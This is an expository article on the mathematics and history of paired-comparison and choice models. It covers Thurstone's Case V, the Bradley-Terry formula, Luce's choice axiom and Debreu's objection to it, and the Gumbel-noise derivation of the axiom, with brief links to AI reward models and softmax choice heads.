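# Luce's Choice Axiom, Gumbel Noise and the Step from Pairwise Comparisons to Full Rankings

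## Comparing items by noisy scores, 1927 to 1958

Statistical models of choice give the probability that a person picks a particular item from several, and models of ranking give the probability that the person puts the items in a particular order. Psychologists developed such models in the 1920s to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the quality of handwriting. At almost the same time, a mathematician developed a closely related model while working on a problem about chess tournaments.

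Developers of language models now use the same mathematics. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how people compare two answers to the same prompt and developers fit a function that scores each answer, so that the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. This model for pairs can't give the probability that a person ranks four answers in a particular order without a further assumption about choices from larger sets. The best-known candidate is Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959.

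### Scores and noise

The choice set is the set of items on offer on one occasion. An item's choice probability is the probability that the person picks it from that set, and it generally changes with the set. For example, an answer that wins 70% of the time against one rival will win less often when two more rivals are added.

A random utility model produces choice probabilities by giving every item a random value on each occasion and letting the item with the highest value win. The values may depend on one another in any way. A Thurstone-type model is much narrower. It gives each item i a fixed score u_i and adds random noise X_i on each occasion. The noise terms are independent and have the same distribution for every item, so items differ only in their scores. Item i wins when u_i + X_i is the largest such sum in the choice set. It is often easier to work with the item's weight, v_i =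 e^(u_i), which is always positive.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, defined this class of models with one technical condition on the noise, which ensures that raising an item's score always raises its chance of winning a pair and that no choice is certain. The class is named after Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago. His 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. He inferred that the observer's response to each specimen varies from one occasion to the next. The most common response corresponds to the score, and the departure from it on a given occasion is the noise.

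Thurstone's general equation lets the noise have a different spread for each specimen and lets the noise in two specimens be correlated:

u_1 − u_2 = x_12 √(σ_1² + σ_2² − 2rσ_1σ_2)

Here σ_1 and σ_2 are the two spreads (standard deviations) and r is the correlation. x_12 is the observed proportion of judgments for specimen 1, converted to standard deviations on a normal curve, so that a proportion of one half becomes 0 and two thirds becomes about 0.43. If every pair has its own r, the scores cannot be recovered, because each new proportion adds a new unknown. With a single r for all pairs, n specimens give n(n − 1)/2 proportions and 2n − 1 unknowns, so the method needs at least five specimens.

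He therefore listed five cases, with more simplifying assumptions in the later ones. Case V sets the correlation to zero and makes all the spreads equal, which gives a Thurstone-type model with normal noise. With the common spread as the unit, the equation becomes u_1 − u_2 = 1.414 x_12. Thurstone thought Case V was suitable only for rather coarse work and expected Case IV, which allows modest differences in spread, to be the most useful.

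Thurstone justified normal noise by arguing that the psychological scale is an artificial construct, so he could space it to make the responses to any one specimen form a normal curve. Normality was thus part of the scale's definition. The definition can still fail, because a spacing that makes the responses normal for one specimen may not do so for its neighbours. Thurstone wanted others to check this against data and suggested that they also try triangular and other distributions.

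### Why only differences matter

Item i beats item j when u_i + X_i is greater than u_j + X_j. Rearranged, the condition is that X_j − X_i is less than u_i − u_j. Write D(x) for the probability that the difference between two noise terms is less than x. Then

P(i beats j) = D(u_i − u_j)

and D settles every pairwise probability once the scores are in place. For normal noise with unit spread, the difference is again normal, with spread √2, so D(x) = Φ(x/√2), where Φ is the cumulative function of the standard normal distribution. This is Case V read from right to left.

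Adding 10 to every score leaves the probability of each comparison's outcome unchanged, so only the differences between scores can be estimated from data. Analysts fix the origin by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero. Equivalently, multiplying every weight by the same factor has no effect.

Noise that adds the same random amount to every item's score also cancels. Thurstone had worried that an observer in a generous mood would overrate both handwriting specimens, which makes their noise correlated. If the mood lifts both by the same amount, the comparison comes out the same. Yellott used this cancellation to show that Case V with the same correlation between every pair of items gives the same choice probabilities as Case V with no correlation, in larger choice sets as well as in pairs. It is therefore impossible to tell from choices alone whether such a shared component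 exists.

D is also symmetric, however lopsided the noise is. Swapping the two items negates the difference but doesn't change its distribution, because both noise terms have the same distribution.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The other pairwise model starts from the weights and makes no mention of noise:

P(i beats j) = v_i/(v_i + v_j)

An item's chance of beating another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights, so an item with weight 2 beats an item with weight 1 two times in three. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this formula in 1929. His paper, which appeared in English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), deals with chess tournaments in which every player meets every other a fixed number of times. David and Edwards (2001) recount in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* that statisticians overlooked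 the paper until the mid-1960s, when John Moon and Leo Moser drew their attention to it. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had found the formula independently in 1952, and it became known by their names. Lester Ford found it again in 1957.

Bradley came to it through food tasting, where tasters tire quickly and judge two samples more reliably than ten. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, analysed a taste test of four variants of one product, with 372 comparisons in all. The fitted weights, scaled to sum to one, were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. No taster had compared the third variant with the fourth, but the weights give a probability of 0.229/(0.229 + 0.143), or about 0.62, that the third would be preferred. The model fitted the observed pairs well. For example, the first variant beat the second 28 times in 140, close to the 24 expected under the model. A test against unrestricted pairwise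 probabilities did not reject the model (a chi-square of 2.02 on 2 degrees of freedom). Bradley reported that the model usually fits data on food and consumer products, and that when it fails, the cause is often an item with some characteristic that the others lack.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by v_i and putting v = e^u gives the same model in terms of scores:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j)))

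The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, so the Bradley-Terry model also has the form D(u_i − u_j), but with a logistic curve instead of Thurstone's normal one.

### Adams and Messick's theorem

Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, showed that no other D, paired with some other way of turning scores into weights, can lead to the same formula. They were comparing Thurstone's model with one that Luce had circulated in mimeograph. For pairs, Luce's model is the Bradley-Terry model.

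Suppose that both descriptions hold, so that v_i/(v_i + v_j) = D(u_i − u_j) for scores anywhere on the real line. Weights must then rise with scores, and one can write v = g(u) for some increasing function g. The odds that i beats j are g(u_i)/g(u_j), and because D depends only on the difference between the scores, so do these odds. Shifting both scores down by u_j leaves the odds unchanged, which gives

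g(u_i)/g(u_j) = g(u_i − u_j)/g(0)

With u_i = y + z and u_j = y, this becomes g(y + z) g(0) = g(y) g(z). Its only increasing solutions are the exponentials g(u) = g(0)e^(ku) with k positive. Substituting them into the formula gives D(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), a logistic curve. The constant k only sets the unit in which scores are measured. Conversely, if D is logistic, setting v = e^(ku) gives the Bradley-Terry formula. A Thurstone-type model therefore agrees with the Bradley-Terry model on pairs exactly when the difference between two noise terms is logistic.

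Case V and the Bradley-Terry model therefore cannot both be right over the whole range of scores. With only two items, both always fit, since each can match any single proportion. The theorem constrains the difference between noise terms but does not specify the distribution of the noise itself. One noise distribution that gives logistic differences is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

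### How far apart the two models are

Take three items. A beats B with probability 2/3, and B beats C with probability 2/3. How often does A beat C?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they are 4 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 0.800. The weights 4, 2 and 1 reproduce all three figures. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives an argument by Thomas Jech for why the odds multiply. If A and C can be compared only through B, A wins when A beats B and B beats C, C wins when both results go the other way, and any other outcome is undecided. In this example, A wins with probability 4/9 and C with probability 1/9, so the odds are again 4 to 1.

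Under normal noise, score differences measured in standard deviations add along the chain. A probability of 2/3 corresponds to a difference of 0.431 standard deviations. Two such steps add to 0.861, which gives a probability of Φ(0.861), or about 0.806.

The gap is 0.0055 before rounding. An experimenter who already knew the two link probabilities exactly would need about 21,000 comparisons of A with C for a gap of that size to equal two standard errors. Lopsided pairs require fewer comparisons. If each link has probability 0.9, A beats C with probability 0.988 in the Bradley-Terry model and 0.995 in Thurstone's normal model. An upset is therefore more than twice as likely in the Bradley-Terry model, and about 1,000 comparisons would be enough. The table adds a third Thurstone-type model, whose noise is exponential (always positive, with density e^(−x)). When both link probabilities are at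 least one half, its chain rule gives the probability that A beats C as 1 minus twice the product of the two links' upset probabilities.

| Probability of each link | A beats C, Bradley-Terry | A beats C, normal noise | A beats C, exponential noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.680 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.778 |
| 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.875 |
| 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.980 |

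Results on real data agree with the arithmetic. Fleckenstein, Freund and Jackson compared the normal and logistic models in 1958 on tests of typewriter carbon paper, and Bradley, who cites their work, describes the two models' results in applications as very similar. Hamilton and colleagues say the same of fitted models in general. Even the exponential model is hard to rule out. Richard Dawkins collected a large body of pairwise data in 1969 to support a threshold theory of choice that makes the same pairwise predictions as exponential noise, and according to Yellott all three models fit those data very well. So the choice between the normal and logistic curves is mostly a matter of convenience for anyone who only wants to predict pairwise comparisons.

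### What pairs leave open

The same is not true of rankings. Suppose a random utility model produces both the pairwise choices and the rankings, so that A beats B whenever A's value is higher. The Bradley-Terry probabilities are still 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 0.8 for A over C. How likely is the order A, B, C?

A stands above B in the orders ABC, ACB and CAB. B stands above C in ABC, BAC and BCA. Adding the probabilities of these two events counts ABC twice, leaves out CBA, and counts every other order once. So 2/3 + 2/3 = 1 + P(ABC) − P(CBA), and P(ABC) = 1/3 + P(CBA). The order CBA has C above A, so its probability is at most 0.2, and nothing else restricts it. P(ABC) can therefore lie anywhere from 0.333 to 0.533, and no amount of pairwise data will narrow that range.

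Requiring the noise to be independent and identically distributed narrows the possible probabilities for a choice from three items, but the pairwise probabilities still do not determine them. A pair depends on one noise difference. A choice from three depends on two differences, which are correlated because both include the first item's noise, and D does not determine their joint distribution. Compare exponential noise with its mirror image, in which each item's value is its score minus an exponential amount. The two models have the same D, so they give the same probabilities for every pair. Let B and C have equal scores, and let A's score be higher by log 2. In both models A beats B with probability 3/4, A beats C with probability 3/4, and B and C are even. Offered all three, a person picks A with probability 7/12 (0.583) in the first model and 2/3 (0.667) in the mirrored one. Adding a second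 rival reduces A's probability less in the mirrored model because no item's value can rise above its score, whereas in the first model each extra rival has its own chance of a very large draw.

The same three pairwise probabilities also fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with weights 3, 1 and 1. Luce's choice axiom requires the probabilities of choosing each item from all three to be proportional to these weights, so A would be chosen with probability 0.600.

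## Luce's choice axiom of 1959

Luce set out his axiom in the book *Individual Choice Behavior*. It links the choices a person makes from one set of items to the choices the same person makes from a smaller or larger set. Write P(i from S) for item i's choice probability when the set S is on offer. If R is a part of S, write P(R from S) for the probability that the pick is one of the items in R. For every item i in R, the axiom requires that

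P(i from S) = P(R from S) × P(i from R)

Suppose a menu has two meat dishes and three fish dishes, and a diner orders fish 60% of the time. The diner orders the sole half the time when offered only the three fish dishes. The axiom then implies that the diner orders the sole from the full menu with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The equation is a claim about behaviour that can be false, even though it has the same form as the ordinary rule for conditional probability. The share of fish orders that are for sole can be calculated from choices off the full menu. P(i from R) is the probability that a diner orders sole on other occasions, when the kitchen has no meat. Under the axiom, the two are equal. A diner who takes the missing meat as a sign of a struggling kitchen, and so orders the plainest fish, violates the axiom.

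Luce's second form of the axiom is about odds:

P(i from S)/P(j from S) = P(i from {i, j})/P(j from {i, j})

The odds of choosing item i over item j are the same in every choice set that contains both. This follows from setting R = {i, j} in the first form, writing the equation once for i and once for j, and dividing one by the other.

### The weight theorem

Suppose that, in every pair, the person sometimes picks each item. Luce proved that the axiom then holds exactly when every item has a positive weight v_i such that

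P(i from S) = v_i/(sum of the weights of all items in S)

With two items in S, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The proof starts by showing that no item has probability zero in a larger set. Suppose that P(i from S) = 0, and let j be any other item in S. The axiom with R = {i, j} gives 0 = P(R from S) × P(i from R). Since P(i from R) is positive, P(R from S) is zero, so the person never picks j from S either. Every item in S then has probability zero, which is impossible because the probabilities add up to one.

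Let U be the set of all items, and let v_i = P(i from U) be the weight of item i. For any item i in a subset S of U, the axiom gives P(i from U) = P(S from U) × P(i from S). Dividing by P(S from U), which is positive and equals the sum of the weights in S, gives the formula P(i from S) = v_i / Σ_{j in S} v_j.

Conversely, if weights exist, the axiom follows. P(R from S) is the sum of the weights in R divided by the sum of the weights in S, and P(i from R) is v_i divided by the sum of the weights in R. When the two are multiplied, the sum over R cancels, which leaves P(i from S).

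The odds form leads to the same formula. Let v_i be the odds of i against a fixed reference item r. In any set that contains r, the odds of i against j are v_i/v_j. Since the odds don't depend on the set, the same ratio holds in sets without r. The probabilities in a set add up to one, so these ratios determine them. The two forms are therefore equivalent whenever the person sometimes picks each item of every pair.

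As with pairs, the only way to change the weights without changing the probabilities is to multiply them all by the same number. If weights v and w give the same probabilities, then v_i/v_j and w_i/w_j both equal the odds of i against j, so v_i/w_i is the same for every item.

The axiom is very restrictive. An experimenter who offers every possible choice set from ten items has 4,097 free probabilities to measure, but under the axiom, nine ratios of weights determine them all.

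Take items A, B and C with weights 4, 2 and 1, the weights that fitted the chain of pairwise comparisons in which A beats B, and B beats C, two times in three. The axiom extends them to all three items at once:

| Choice set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| B and C | | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A and C | 4/5 | | 1/5 |
| A, B and C | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |

The person picks A or B from the full set with probability 6/7, and picks A from the pair with probability 2/3. The product is 4/7, the probability of picking A from the full set, as the first form requires. When C joins A and B, it takes 2/21 from A and 1/21 from B. Under the axiom, a new item takes probability from the others in proportion to what they had, regardless of which items it resembles.

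### Items that are never chosen

Luce's 1959 axiom has a second clause, which most later accounts leave out. The product equation applies only to sets in which the person sometimes picks each item of every pair. Under the second clause, an item that the person never picks over some other item in the set can be removed without changing the probability of any other pick.

The second clause allows for a listener who, when asked which of two tones is louder, always picks a loud tone over a soft one but sometimes confuses a medium tone with either. When all three tones are presented, the soft tone drops out, and the listener chooses between loud and medium with the same probabilities as when only those two are presented. Luce's 1957 version, which applied the product equation to all sets, including those with zero probabilities, rules this listener out. Under that version, the soft tone would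 have probability zero in the set of three. Because the equation preserves the odds between soft and medium, the medium tone would also have probability zero in that set, and it could then never be chosen over the loud tone in a pair.

Early critics called Luce's treatment of zero probabilities artificial. In *Threshold Luce Rules*, Horan (2018) answered them with a model that handles zero probabilities as Luce did. Each item has a range of values. The person first discards any item whose whole range lies below that of another item on offer, then picks among the rest with probability proportional to weight. Horan proved that choices fit this model if and only if they satisfy the original axiom, including its second clause, and a transitivity condition. This condition requires that i always beat k if i beats j at least half the time, j beats k at least half the time, and one of those two results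 is certain.

### The product rule for pairs

The weights put a condition on pairwise choices alone. For any three items,

P(i beats j) × P(j beats k) × P(k beats i) = P(j beats i) × P(k beats j) × P(i beats k)

In terms of the weights, both sides have the numerator v_i × v_j × v_k and the same product of three sums as the denominator. The left side describes a cycle in which i beats j, j beats k and k beats i, and the right side describes the opposite cycle. People can contradict themselves under this rule, but the two cycles must be equally common. For A, B and C, the left side is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 and the right side is 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5, and both equal 4/45. If each item beat the next two times in three, as in a noisy game of rock, paper, scissors, the two sides would be 8/27 and 1/27, and no weights would fit.

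Luce and Patrick Suppes showed in 1965 that the rule is also sufficient. If every pair has been compared, each item in a pair sometimes wins, and every triple obeys the rule, then the Bradley-Terry model fits all the pairs. Each item's weight is again its odds of beating a reference item. In Bradley's taste test, the tasters compared five pairs, and the model's four weights have three free ratios. That leaves two independent constraints to test, which are the two degrees of freedom in his test.

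Pairwise choice probabilities that obey the product rule don't constrain choices from larger sets such as {A, B, C}, which are made on separate occasions. Results from pairs alone can't directly violate the choice axiom, because the axiom compares choices from a set with choices from a smaller set inside it, and the only smaller sets inside a pair are single items.

Assuming a random utility model helps only a little, as it did for the order A, B, C. Under such a model, A is the best of the three when it beats both B and C. It loses to B with probability 1/3 and to C with probability 1/5. If the two losses never happen together, A wins with probability 1 − 1/3 − 1/5 = 7/15, or 0.467. If A loses to B whenever it loses to C, A wins with probability 2/3, or 0.667. The axiom gives 4/7, or 0.571, but every value from 0.467 to 0.667 is compatible with the same pairwise probabilities.

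### When only some choice sets are observed

Luce's theorem assumes data on every choice set, and the product rule assumes data on every pair, but most experiments have neither. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, found the condition under which data from any collection of choice sets are consistent with the Luce rule.

Choice data can contradict the weights even when neither the axiom nor the product rule can be checked directly. Suppose an experimenter offers a fourth item, D, against each of A, B and C in turn, and also offers A, B and C together. The axiom cannot be checked directly because no observed set lies inside another, and the product rule cannot because no three of the pairs form a triangle. But if A beats D four times in five and B beats D two times in three, then A has four times the weight of D and B has twice the weight of D. For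 the weights to fit, people offered A, B and C must therefore pick A twice as often as B.

The condition, which Alós-Ferrer and Mihm call the General Product Rule, covers such cases by following cycles through the observed sets. Start at any item, move to another item in the same observed set, and continue, changing sets where they overlap, until the path returns to its start. For each step from i to j within a set S, record P(i from S) and P(j from S). The product of the first numbers must equal the product of the second. Take the cycle from A to B in the set of three, from B to D in their pair, and from D back to A in theirs. With weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, the products are

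4/7 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 2/7 × 1/3 × 4/5 = 8/105

A cycle through three pairs gives the old product rule, and a cycle that goes from i to j in one choice set and back to i in another implies that the odds of i against j are the same in both sets.

Weights exist exactly when every such cycle balances. To prove that balance is enough, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give one item the weight 1 and find the weight of any other by multiplying odds along a path to it. Any two paths to the same item give the same weight, because one path followed by the other in reverse is a cycle, and every cycle balances. The theorem also covers zero probabilities, because the cycles pass only through items that people sometimes pick from the set in question, and the weights apply to choices among those items.

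The result also lets researchers work out in advance what an experiment can achieve, at least if people sometimes pick each item on offer. The data fix the relative weights of two items only if a path connects them. They predict choices from a new set if paths already connect all its items. They can contradict the weights only if some cycle passes through at least two different sets without visiting an item twice. Many experiments in economics and psychology only compare each item with one reference item. This design fixes all the weights and predicts every other choice, but it contains no cycle, so any results would fit.

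If the axiom holds, comparing A with B and B with C is enough to predict the choice among all three. An experimenter who also compares A with C can test the Bradley-Terry model, but to test the prediction for three items, the experimenter must offer all three together at least some of the time.

### Arrow's condition of the same name

The odds form of Luce's axiom is often called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name the economist Kenneth Arrow had already used in his theory of voting for the condition that society's ranking of two options may depend only on how the voters rank those two. Writers usually compare Luce's axiom with a different condition that Arrow studied, which concerns the choices of a single person. If a smaller set drawn from a larger one contains some of the items the person might choose from the larger set, then those are exactly the items the person might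 choose from the smaller set. For example, someone who always picks soup from soup, salad and fish must always pick soup from soup and salad.

Arrow's condition does not involve probabilities, and it rules out almost nothing for the choices in this section. If every item in every set has some chance of being picked, the condition holds whatever the probabilities are. For example, adding C to the options could change A from twice as likely as B to half as likely, and the condition would still hold.

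In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) took Luce's axiom in its 1957 form and dropped the assumption that every item has a positive probability of being chosen. They showed that the axiom then holds exactly when two conditions are met. First, the items a person might choose satisfy Arrow's condition, so they are the best items according to some fixed preference. Second, when the set shrinks, those that remain keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Luce's axiom is thus Arrow's condition plus a rule for how a person breaks ties.

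### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu criticized the tie-breaking part in 1960 with an example that *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) quotes at length. A listener can choose a recording of Debussy's quartet or one of two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony, by the same orchestra under different conductors. The listener picks Debussy with probability 3/5 when the only alternative is one of the Beethoven recordings, and is indifferent between the two Beethoven recordings.

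The weights are 3 for Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven recording, so the axiom gives Debussy a probability of 3/7 when all three are available. The listener would be more likely to choose Debussy than Beethoven when there is one Beethoven recording, but more likely to choose Beethoven when there are two. Most people would expect the second recording not to affect the choice between composers, leaving Debussy at 3/5 and each Beethoven recording at 1/5. According to Kruis and colleagues, comparable experiments have since confirmed that intuition.

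The problem does not show up in the pairwise data. The three pairs satisfy the product rule, since 3/5 × 1/2 × 2/5 gives the same result in either direction.

The better-known version of the example uses buses. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) and many other works credit it to Debreu, though Horan credits Daniel McFadden with adapting the example in 1974. A commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. Under the axiom, the commuter takes each of the three with probability 1/3, so the train's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. One would expect 1/2 for the train and 1/4 for each bus, which changes the odds of train against red bus from even to 2 to 1. If the company added nine such buses instead of one, the train's probability under the axiom would be 1/11.

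The same difficulty has turned up in AI systems that choose from a list of options. Many of them give each option a score u and use the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This is Luce's formula with v = e^u. Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, gave one such model a customer's question about credit card fees. It assigned probability 0.911 to the correct option and 0.030 to an option about finding cash machines. After they added five paraphrases of the cash machine option, the correct option's probability fell to 0.169.

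Luce's formula accounts for only a small part of that fall. Five exact copies with unchanged scores would have lowered the correct option to about 0.79. The odds between the correct option and the original wrong one also changed, from 31 to 1 in favour to more than 3 to 1 against, although the axiom requires them to stay the same. This model reads all the options together, so an added option can change the scores of the others. The axiom holds exactly for models that score each option separately. Using one of these, Ahmmed and Tuhin divided each option's weight by an estimate of how many near-copies it had. This raised accuracy from 57% to 74% when the list included five paraphrases of a wrong option. The same correction would halve each bus's weight and return the train's probability to 1/2.

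### Replies to Debreu

When Luce reviewed the axiom in 1977, he thought its greatest strength might be as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", a standard for consistent choice, and gave this as one reason people still used it. He had made the same claim in 1957 and 1959, so he was not retreating in response to Debreu's example.

The theorem of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues partly supports Luce. It shows that anyone who satisfies the axiom chooses only items that are best under some consistent preference, but Debreu's listener, who violates the axiom, does that too. The listener finds all three records acceptable, and only the frequency of each choice changes. Settling on a composer first and a conductor second does not seem irrational. Some authors nevertheless treat the axiom as the definition of rational choice. When Kruis and colleagues quote Debreu, they replace his words "the axiom"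 with "rationality".

Kruis and colleagues explain the listener's choices differently, with a model borrowed from the physics of magnets. Options switch on and off and inhibit one another until the person settles on one. If the process runs long enough, choices follow Luce's formula. If the person stops as soon as only one option is left, strong inhibition between the two Beethoven recordings gives probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. So the axiom could describe someone with unlimited time to decide. But Kruis and colleagues chose the strengths of the links to reproduce Debreu's numbers, so the fit is only evidence that such a mechanism is possible.

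Another way to defend the axiom is to limit its scope. If the two Beethoven recordings count as one item, the axiom gives the right answer for the choice between composers. Duplicates also cause no problem when every item has the same number of them. Yellott imagined offering a person coffee, tea and milk, first one cup of each and then several identical cups of each. Under the axiom, the total probability of choosing coffee is the same both times. If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, doubling every item leaves A's total probability at 8/14, or 4/7, while doubling only C lowers it to 4/8. The weakness of this defence is that someone has to decide in advance what counts as a duplicate, and most real options are only partly alike.

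The psychologist Amos Tversky replaced the axiom in 1972 with a model called elimination by aspects, which handles items that are partly alike. Each item has a set of weighted features. The person picks a feature with probability proportional to its weight, discards every item that lacks it, and repeats this with the remaining features until one item is left. The person ignores any feature that all the remaining items share. If "Debussy" has weight 3, "Beethoven's eighth" has weight 2, and the conductors have equal, tiny weights, the person picks Debussy about 3/5 of the time whether there are one or two Beethoven recordings. When there are two, the person picks each equally often. If no two items share a feature, the first feature picked leaves only one item, and the model reduces to Luce's.

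Debreu's example is just as much a problem for Thurstone-type models. If a train and a blue bus each tie with a red bus in pairwise comparisons, any such model gives all three the same score, and so each has probability 1/3. In the example with records, Thurstone's Case V gives Debussy a probability of about 0.44, hardly better than Luce's 0.43. Letting similar items share part of their noise solves the problem, but the resulting model is no longer Thurstone-type.

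A random utility model with shared noise can fit Debreu's listener, who breaks the choice axiom, but it cannot explain some other choices. Kruis and colleagues describe an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Tversky in which people chose between six dollars and a good pen, and 36% took the pen. When the experimenters added a worse pen, 2% took it and the share taking the good pen rose to 46%. No random utility model allows this increase if the worse pen leaves the values of the other two options unchanged, because an added option can then turn an existing option's win into a loss but never a loss into a win.

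## Gumbel noise and the axiom, 1965 to 1974

Luce's axiom does not involve noise, but Luce knew that Adams and Messick had proved that a Thurstone-type model agrees with it on pairs exactly when the differences between noise terms are logistic. According to Yellott, Luce still did not know what distribution the noise itself must have for its differences to be logistic, or whether any noise distribution would make the model satisfy the axiom for choices from three or more items.

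In 1960, H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak proved that whenever choice probabilities satisfy the axiom, some random utility model produces them. According to McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), their proof established that a suitable joint distribution of the random values exists, but did not construct one. It therefore didn't settle whether the noise could be independent. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley showed that it could, using noise with a Gumbel distribution. Luce and Suppes reported this result in 1965.

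### The Gumbel distribution

A random amount X has the standard Gumbel distribution if, for every number x,

P(X ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x))

The standard Gumbel density, exp(−x − e^(−x)), has a single peak at 0 and a much longer right tail than left. A draw exceeds 3 about once in 20 times but falls below −3 only about twice in a billion. The long right tail pulls the mean up to about 0.577 (Euler's constant). The variance is π²/6, so the standard deviation is about 1.28. Replacing x by (x − m)/s moves the peak to m, called the location, and stretches the curve horizontally by a factor of s, called the scale.

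Older papers call the Gumbel distribution the double exponential. McFadden called it the Weibull, and Heckman (2023) still does in *Conditional Logit Models*, although most statisticians now use "Weibull" for a different distribution.

The distribution first became prominent in the study of extremes, such as the largest of many random values. Take n independent exponential variables, each of which is at most x with probability 1 − e^(−x). Their maximum grows roughly like log n, so subtract log n from it. The result is at most x when all n variables are at most x + log n, which has probability

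(1 − e^(−x)/n)^n

As n grows, this quickly approaches exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel formula. At x = 0 the probability is 0.349 for ten variables and 0.366 for a hundred, and the limit is 0.368. Many other starting distributions, including the normal, lead to the same limit after suitable rescaling. In 1928, a year after Thurstone's paper, Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett showed that only three types of limit are possible for a maximum, and the Gumbel is one of them. Thurstone would in effect have discovered the choice axiom if he had used the Gumbel, but Yellott thought it unlikely that he would have hit on such an obscure distribution.

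Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, uses this origin to motivate Gumbel noise. If the value a person puts on an item reflects the best of a wide range of possibilities, that value should be roughly Gumbel. If the person instead adds up many small considerations, the noise would be roughly normal, by the central limit theorem. Neither account is obviously right. Betancourt also favors the Gumbel for a practical reason, which is that it is the only distribution arising as a limit of maxima that gives simple formulas for choice probabilities.

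### The Holman-Marley theorem

Suppose that every item's noise is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution. Holman and Marley's theorem says that for every choice set S,

P(i from S) = v_i/(sum of the weights of all items in S)

where v_i = e^(u_i), as before. By Luce's weight theorem, these probabilities satisfy the axiom. The converse is immediate. If choice probabilities satisfy the axiom and none of them is zero, they have weights, and a Gumbel model with scores u_i = log v_i reproduces them.

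The proof turns noisy scores into waiting times. Let T_i = e^(−(u_i + X_i)). Since e^(−x) falls as x rises, the item with the highest noisy score is the one with the smallest T_i. For any positive t, T_i is greater than t when X_i is less than −log t − u_i. Putting that value into the Gumbel formula gives

P(T_i > t) = exp(−exp(log t + u_i)) = e^(−v_i t)

So T_i has an exponential distribution with rate v_i. This is the distribution of the wait for an event whose chance of happening in the next second is the same however long one has already waited. The average wait is 1/v_i.

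Item i wins if its wait ends at some time t while all the other waits are still running. The density of T_i at t is v_i e^(−v_i t), and the wait of another item j is still running with probability e^(−v_j t). The noise terms are independent, so these multiply. Let V be the sum of the weights in S. Integrating over all the times at which item i could win gives

P(i from S) = ∫ v_i e^(−v_i t) × (product of e^(−v_j t) over the other items) dt = v_i ∫ e^(−Vt) dt = v_i/V

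with both integrals running from zero to infinity.

The table shows a person choosing once among A, B and C, which have weights 4, 2 and 1. The noise values are three possible draws.

| Item | Weight | Score | Noise | Noisy score | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.386 | −0.186 | 1.201 | 0.301 |
| B | 2 | 0.693 | 1.500 | 2.193 | 0.112 |
| C | 1 | 0.000 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.511 |

B has the highest noisy score and the shortest wait, so the person picks B. Over many occasions this happens 2/7 of the time.

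The waiting times also help explain why the odds stay fixed. In this picture, each item has an alarm clock that rings at random, at an average rate of four times an hour for A, twice for B and once for C. The person picks the item whose clock rings first. If only A and B are available, A's clock is twice as likely as B's to ring first. If C is added, its clock sometimes rings first, but it doesn't speed up or slow down the other two, so A is still twice as likely as B to be first. How long a clock has been running doesn't affect how much longer it will take to ring, so after the first ring the remaining clocks behave as if they had just started, which is how the same model yields a formula for full rankings.

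Computer scientists have used the theorem in the other direction, to generate choices from known weights. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) describes how a program can pick an option with probability proportional to its weight, without first adding up the weights, by adding Gumbel noise to each score and choosing the option with the largest sum. To generate the noise, the program draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log U). *A Poisson process model for Monte Carlo* (2016) extends the race between clocks to choices from a continuous range of options.

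### Differences between Gumbel terms

The theorem also answers Luce's first question. With two items in the choice set, it gives

D(u_i − u_j) = v_i/(v_i + v_j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j)))

The scores can differ by any amount, so D is the logistic curve over its whole range. The difference between two independent standard Gumbel terms is therefore logistic, and it is symmetric even though each term is skewed.

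Other noise distributions have the same property. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) notes that mirror-image Gumbel noise, which has its long tail on the left, gives the same logistic differences and so the same model for pairs. With three items, the two kinds of noise give different probabilities. If A, B and C keep their scores from the table but receive mirrored noise, the pairwise probabilities are still 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5. The waiting-time calculation now uses the longest wait instead of the shortest, and it gives 0.610 for A, 0.286 for B and 0.105 for C, compared with 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143 under the axiom. The odds of A against B are 2 to 1 when those two are alone and about 2.13 to 1 when C is present, so an answer to Luce's first question need not be an answer to his second.

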